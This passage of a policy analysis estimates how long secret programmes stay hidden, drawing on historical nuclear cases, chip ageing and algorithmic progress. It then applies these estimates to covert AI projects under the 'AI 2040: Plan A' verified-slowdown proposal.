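| 20 | 36% | 42% | 55% |
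| 30 | 21% | 29% | 45% |
| 50 | 8% | 17% | 35% |

If *b*, the chance of a shared blind spot, is 30%, the chance of staying secret never falls below 30%, however long the rival waits. More satellites would raise *h* but not change *b*. A rival can lower *b* only by adding a source that works differently from the others, or by questioning its own assumptions about where to look.

### Rates from past cases

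The record of nuclear plants is probably the best source of real hazard rates for discovery. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced a dataset on countries' capacity to make nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012. It identified 31 countries with that capacity, far more than have built the weapons. Fuhrmann's published version, *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, covers 253 plants, gives their dates of construction and operation, and marks those that a state may have built in secret.

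A simple estimate of the hazard divides the number of discoveries by the total years of secrecy. This requires knowing when a foreign government first found out about each secret plant, and that date is often classified. The better-known cases allow a rough estimate. The first row below uses the Dimona reactor and the sites in Iraq, Brazil, Syria, Iran (two) and North Korea. It leaves out Dimona's underground plant because American experts predicted it before Israel had finished it.

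| Cases | Discoveries | Years of secrecy | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven disguised nuclear sites | 7 | about 30 | 23% | 0.03% |
| Biopreparat, Colossus, Crypto AG | 3 | 96 | 3% | 39% |
| All ten | 10 | about 126 | 8% | 8% |

A thirty-year secret looks either almost impossible or fairly likely, depending on the cases chosen. The cases that make it look fairly likely are famous partly because they stayed secret so long, so the discovery rate estimated from them is probably too low for a typical programme.

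The main problem is that any dataset leaves out the secrets nobody has found, and a larger dataset would not fix this. Imagine that states started 100 programmes 20 years ago, each with a 5% chance of being discovered in any given year. Rivals would by now have discovered about 64 of them, after an average of 8.8 years. A historian who knew only about those 64 would calculate an annual chance of 11%, more than twice the true figure. To correct the error, the historian would need to know that another 36 programmes were still secret.

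Chip accounting suffers less from this problem because it starts with what the factories produced, but no comparable total exists for secret drone depots.

### Ageing chips and shrinking needs

How quickly a hidden stock of chips falls behind depends partly on performance per watt, the computing a chip does for each unit of power. If this grows 1.6-fold a year, new chips after ten years will be 1.6^10, or about 110, times as efficient as the hidden ones. Slower growth gives a much smaller gap:

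| Yearly growth in performance per watt | Advantage of new chips after 10 years | Power they need to match an old 130 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 6-fold | 21 MW |
| 1.4-fold | 29-fold | 4.5 MW |
| 1.6-fold | 110-fold | 1.2 MW |

Even the rate in the first row may be too fast. The best data centres of 2026 do only about 1.2 times as much computing per watt as a site full of H100s, which date from 2022. But that figure measures computing in H100-equivalents, which may understate the improvement because newer chips gain more when they calculate with less precise numbers, as many AI models now do.

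A hidden stock falls further behind as the world's total computing capacity grows 3.3-fold each year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* starts from fourfold yearly growth in the computing power used in the largest training runs and finds that a unified national project could speed this up, though such rates are unlikely to last for decades.

If a state replaces its chips every five years to keep up, it makes six large purchases in 30 years. If each purchase has a 5% chance of exposing the programme, the chance that at least one does is 26%. A state that buys only once takes the 5% risk once and accepts that its chips will fall behind. But replacing chips also helps the state, because more efficient chips can do the same work in a smaller building with less cooling.

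Better algorithms help the hidden programme further by reducing the computing that a task requires. For language models, that requirement fell roughly threefold each year in the decade to 2023. If that pace continued, a task that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 in about two years. Below that size, outsiders start to miss even sites that nobody is hiding. The same tenfold drop would take a little over three years if the requirement halved each year, and nearly six if it fell 1.5-fold each year.

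Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for AI falls. Secret chip factories might eventually become feasible too, but they would still be larger than the data centres they supplied and so easier to find.

Whether time helps or hurts the hidden programme depends on its aim. A state that wants to match the world's best AI has to keep buying chips, whereas software for a fixed job, such as steering a drone towards a lorry, takes less computing to train every year. A state could already train a simple version on a single chip. Rivals can make that job harder with new decoys and jammers, but computing would probably still add very little to the chance that a secret drone force is discovered. Most of that risk would come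 from its staff, factories and test flights.

### Plan A's hidden project

For frontier AI, one recent estimate puts a number on how long a hidden project would need. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They present it as a recommendation and do not predict that it will happen. A supplement on covert projects contains their detailed calculations, but several of the figures in circulation are second-hand:

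| Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden | Second-hand, from Astral Codex Ten |
| A project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to become decisive | Second-hand, from Astral Codex Ten |
| In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project reaches superintelligence in about 2044 | Second-hand, from a reader's comment |
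| That project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents | The authors' own reply to the reader |

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote some of Plan A's text but is not one of its authors. His 1.5% would be 3 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as the authors gave the hidden project in their reply. A state might be able to hide something closer to his figure, although this branch of the scenario may assume something closer to theirs.

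In the scenario, the slowdown starts in early 2030, about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan, a reader asked why a hidden project would then need more than ten years to do one year's work.

The authors replied that computing power drives progress, and that the hidden project has very little. Open projects use about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents for AI research, which is 200 times the hidden project's 500,000. They also want countries to improve AI mainly by adding chips and to limit progress in algorithms, because a hidden project could copy better algorithms but not the extra chips.

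A toy calculation, much simpler than the authors' model, shows how much depends on those limits. In its first year the hidden project does 1/200 of the missing year's work. If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, it does *a*/200 in the second year, *a*²/200 in the third, and so on. It finishes after *t* years, when

(*a*^*t* − 1) ÷ (*a* − 1) = 200.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years needed with 500,000 H100-equivalents | Years needed with 3 million |
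|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 18 | 10 |
| 1.5-fold | 11 | 7 |
| 2-fold | 8 | 5 |
| 3-fold | 5 | 4 |

On these assumptions, the smaller project needs more than a decade only if algorithms improve less than about 1.6-fold a year, and the larger one only if they improve less than 1.25-fold. Algorithms improved threefold a year in the decade to 2023, well above both rates, so the agreement would have to slow research drastically as well as track chips.

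One critic thought that regulators would struggle to slow algorithmic progress by more than half, because companies would disguise their advances as minor improvements and officials would take months to respond. Halving a pace of threefold a year gives about 1.7-fold, at which the smaller project would need about nine years. Another critic feared that researchers would discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware was enough. The plan requires AI companies to publish their research, so a hidden project could read about the discovery too.

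The scenario acknowledges this danger in a passage that *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which lets an AI system keep learning while it is in use. The passage says this would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. The American president and Xi Jinping threaten each other before agreeing to ban the technique. The essay objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes except this kind of bargaining.

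In the discussion, the authors answered that Plan A includes substantial measures to slow algorithmic progress. They expect compulsory publication to help, because a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can use at once. According to another participant, however, one of the authors has since accepted that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. Some readers thought a breakthrough on small hardware unlikely, and one estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. If that is right, a hidden project could make few such discoveries itself, but it could still copy those of the open projects.

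The reader who feared an efficient algorithm wanted governments to restrict publication instead. Another participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would then both have the algorithm and could each run it secretly. Restricting publication might keep the algorithm from smaller groups, but it would make the agreement between the two governments harder to trust.

A hidden project's chips could wear out before better algorithms allowed it to finish. One reader guessed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. In the toy calculation, 500,000 H100-equivalents would do only about 60% of the work in five years, even with algorithms improving threefold a year. The project would then need replacements while inspectors were tracking every new chip. With 3 million H100-equivalents and the same progress, it would finish before the chips wore out.

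The same reader proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, so that nobody could quickly resume the race. According to the paper, this might be as good as Plan A, but it would make a hidden project more dangerous. A state with 100,000 hidden chips has little advantage while public AI keeps improving, but could take the lead if everyone else stops.

These estimates all assume that nobody finds the project while it is running. The authors think rivals would very likely detect one of this size, and in the scenario rivals are very confident by 2040 that none exists. That confidence rests partly on lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks developed with AI's help, and would be lower without them. The reader who wanted to dismantle the factories put the chance that spies would uncover a hidden project at over 70%. A 70% chance over the fourteen years from 2030 to 2044 is equivalent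 to a chance of about 8% in each year that the project is still hidden.

Another participant expected the amount of hidden computing to shrink over time. New leaders or staff might change their minds and talk, owners might sell chips to a buy-back programme, and intelligence agencies would have more years to search. These developments could raise the hazard, whereas better concealment would lower it. If the two effects cancelled out and the hazard stayed at 5% a year, a hidden project that needed fourteen years would have a 49% chance of finishing before a rival found it.
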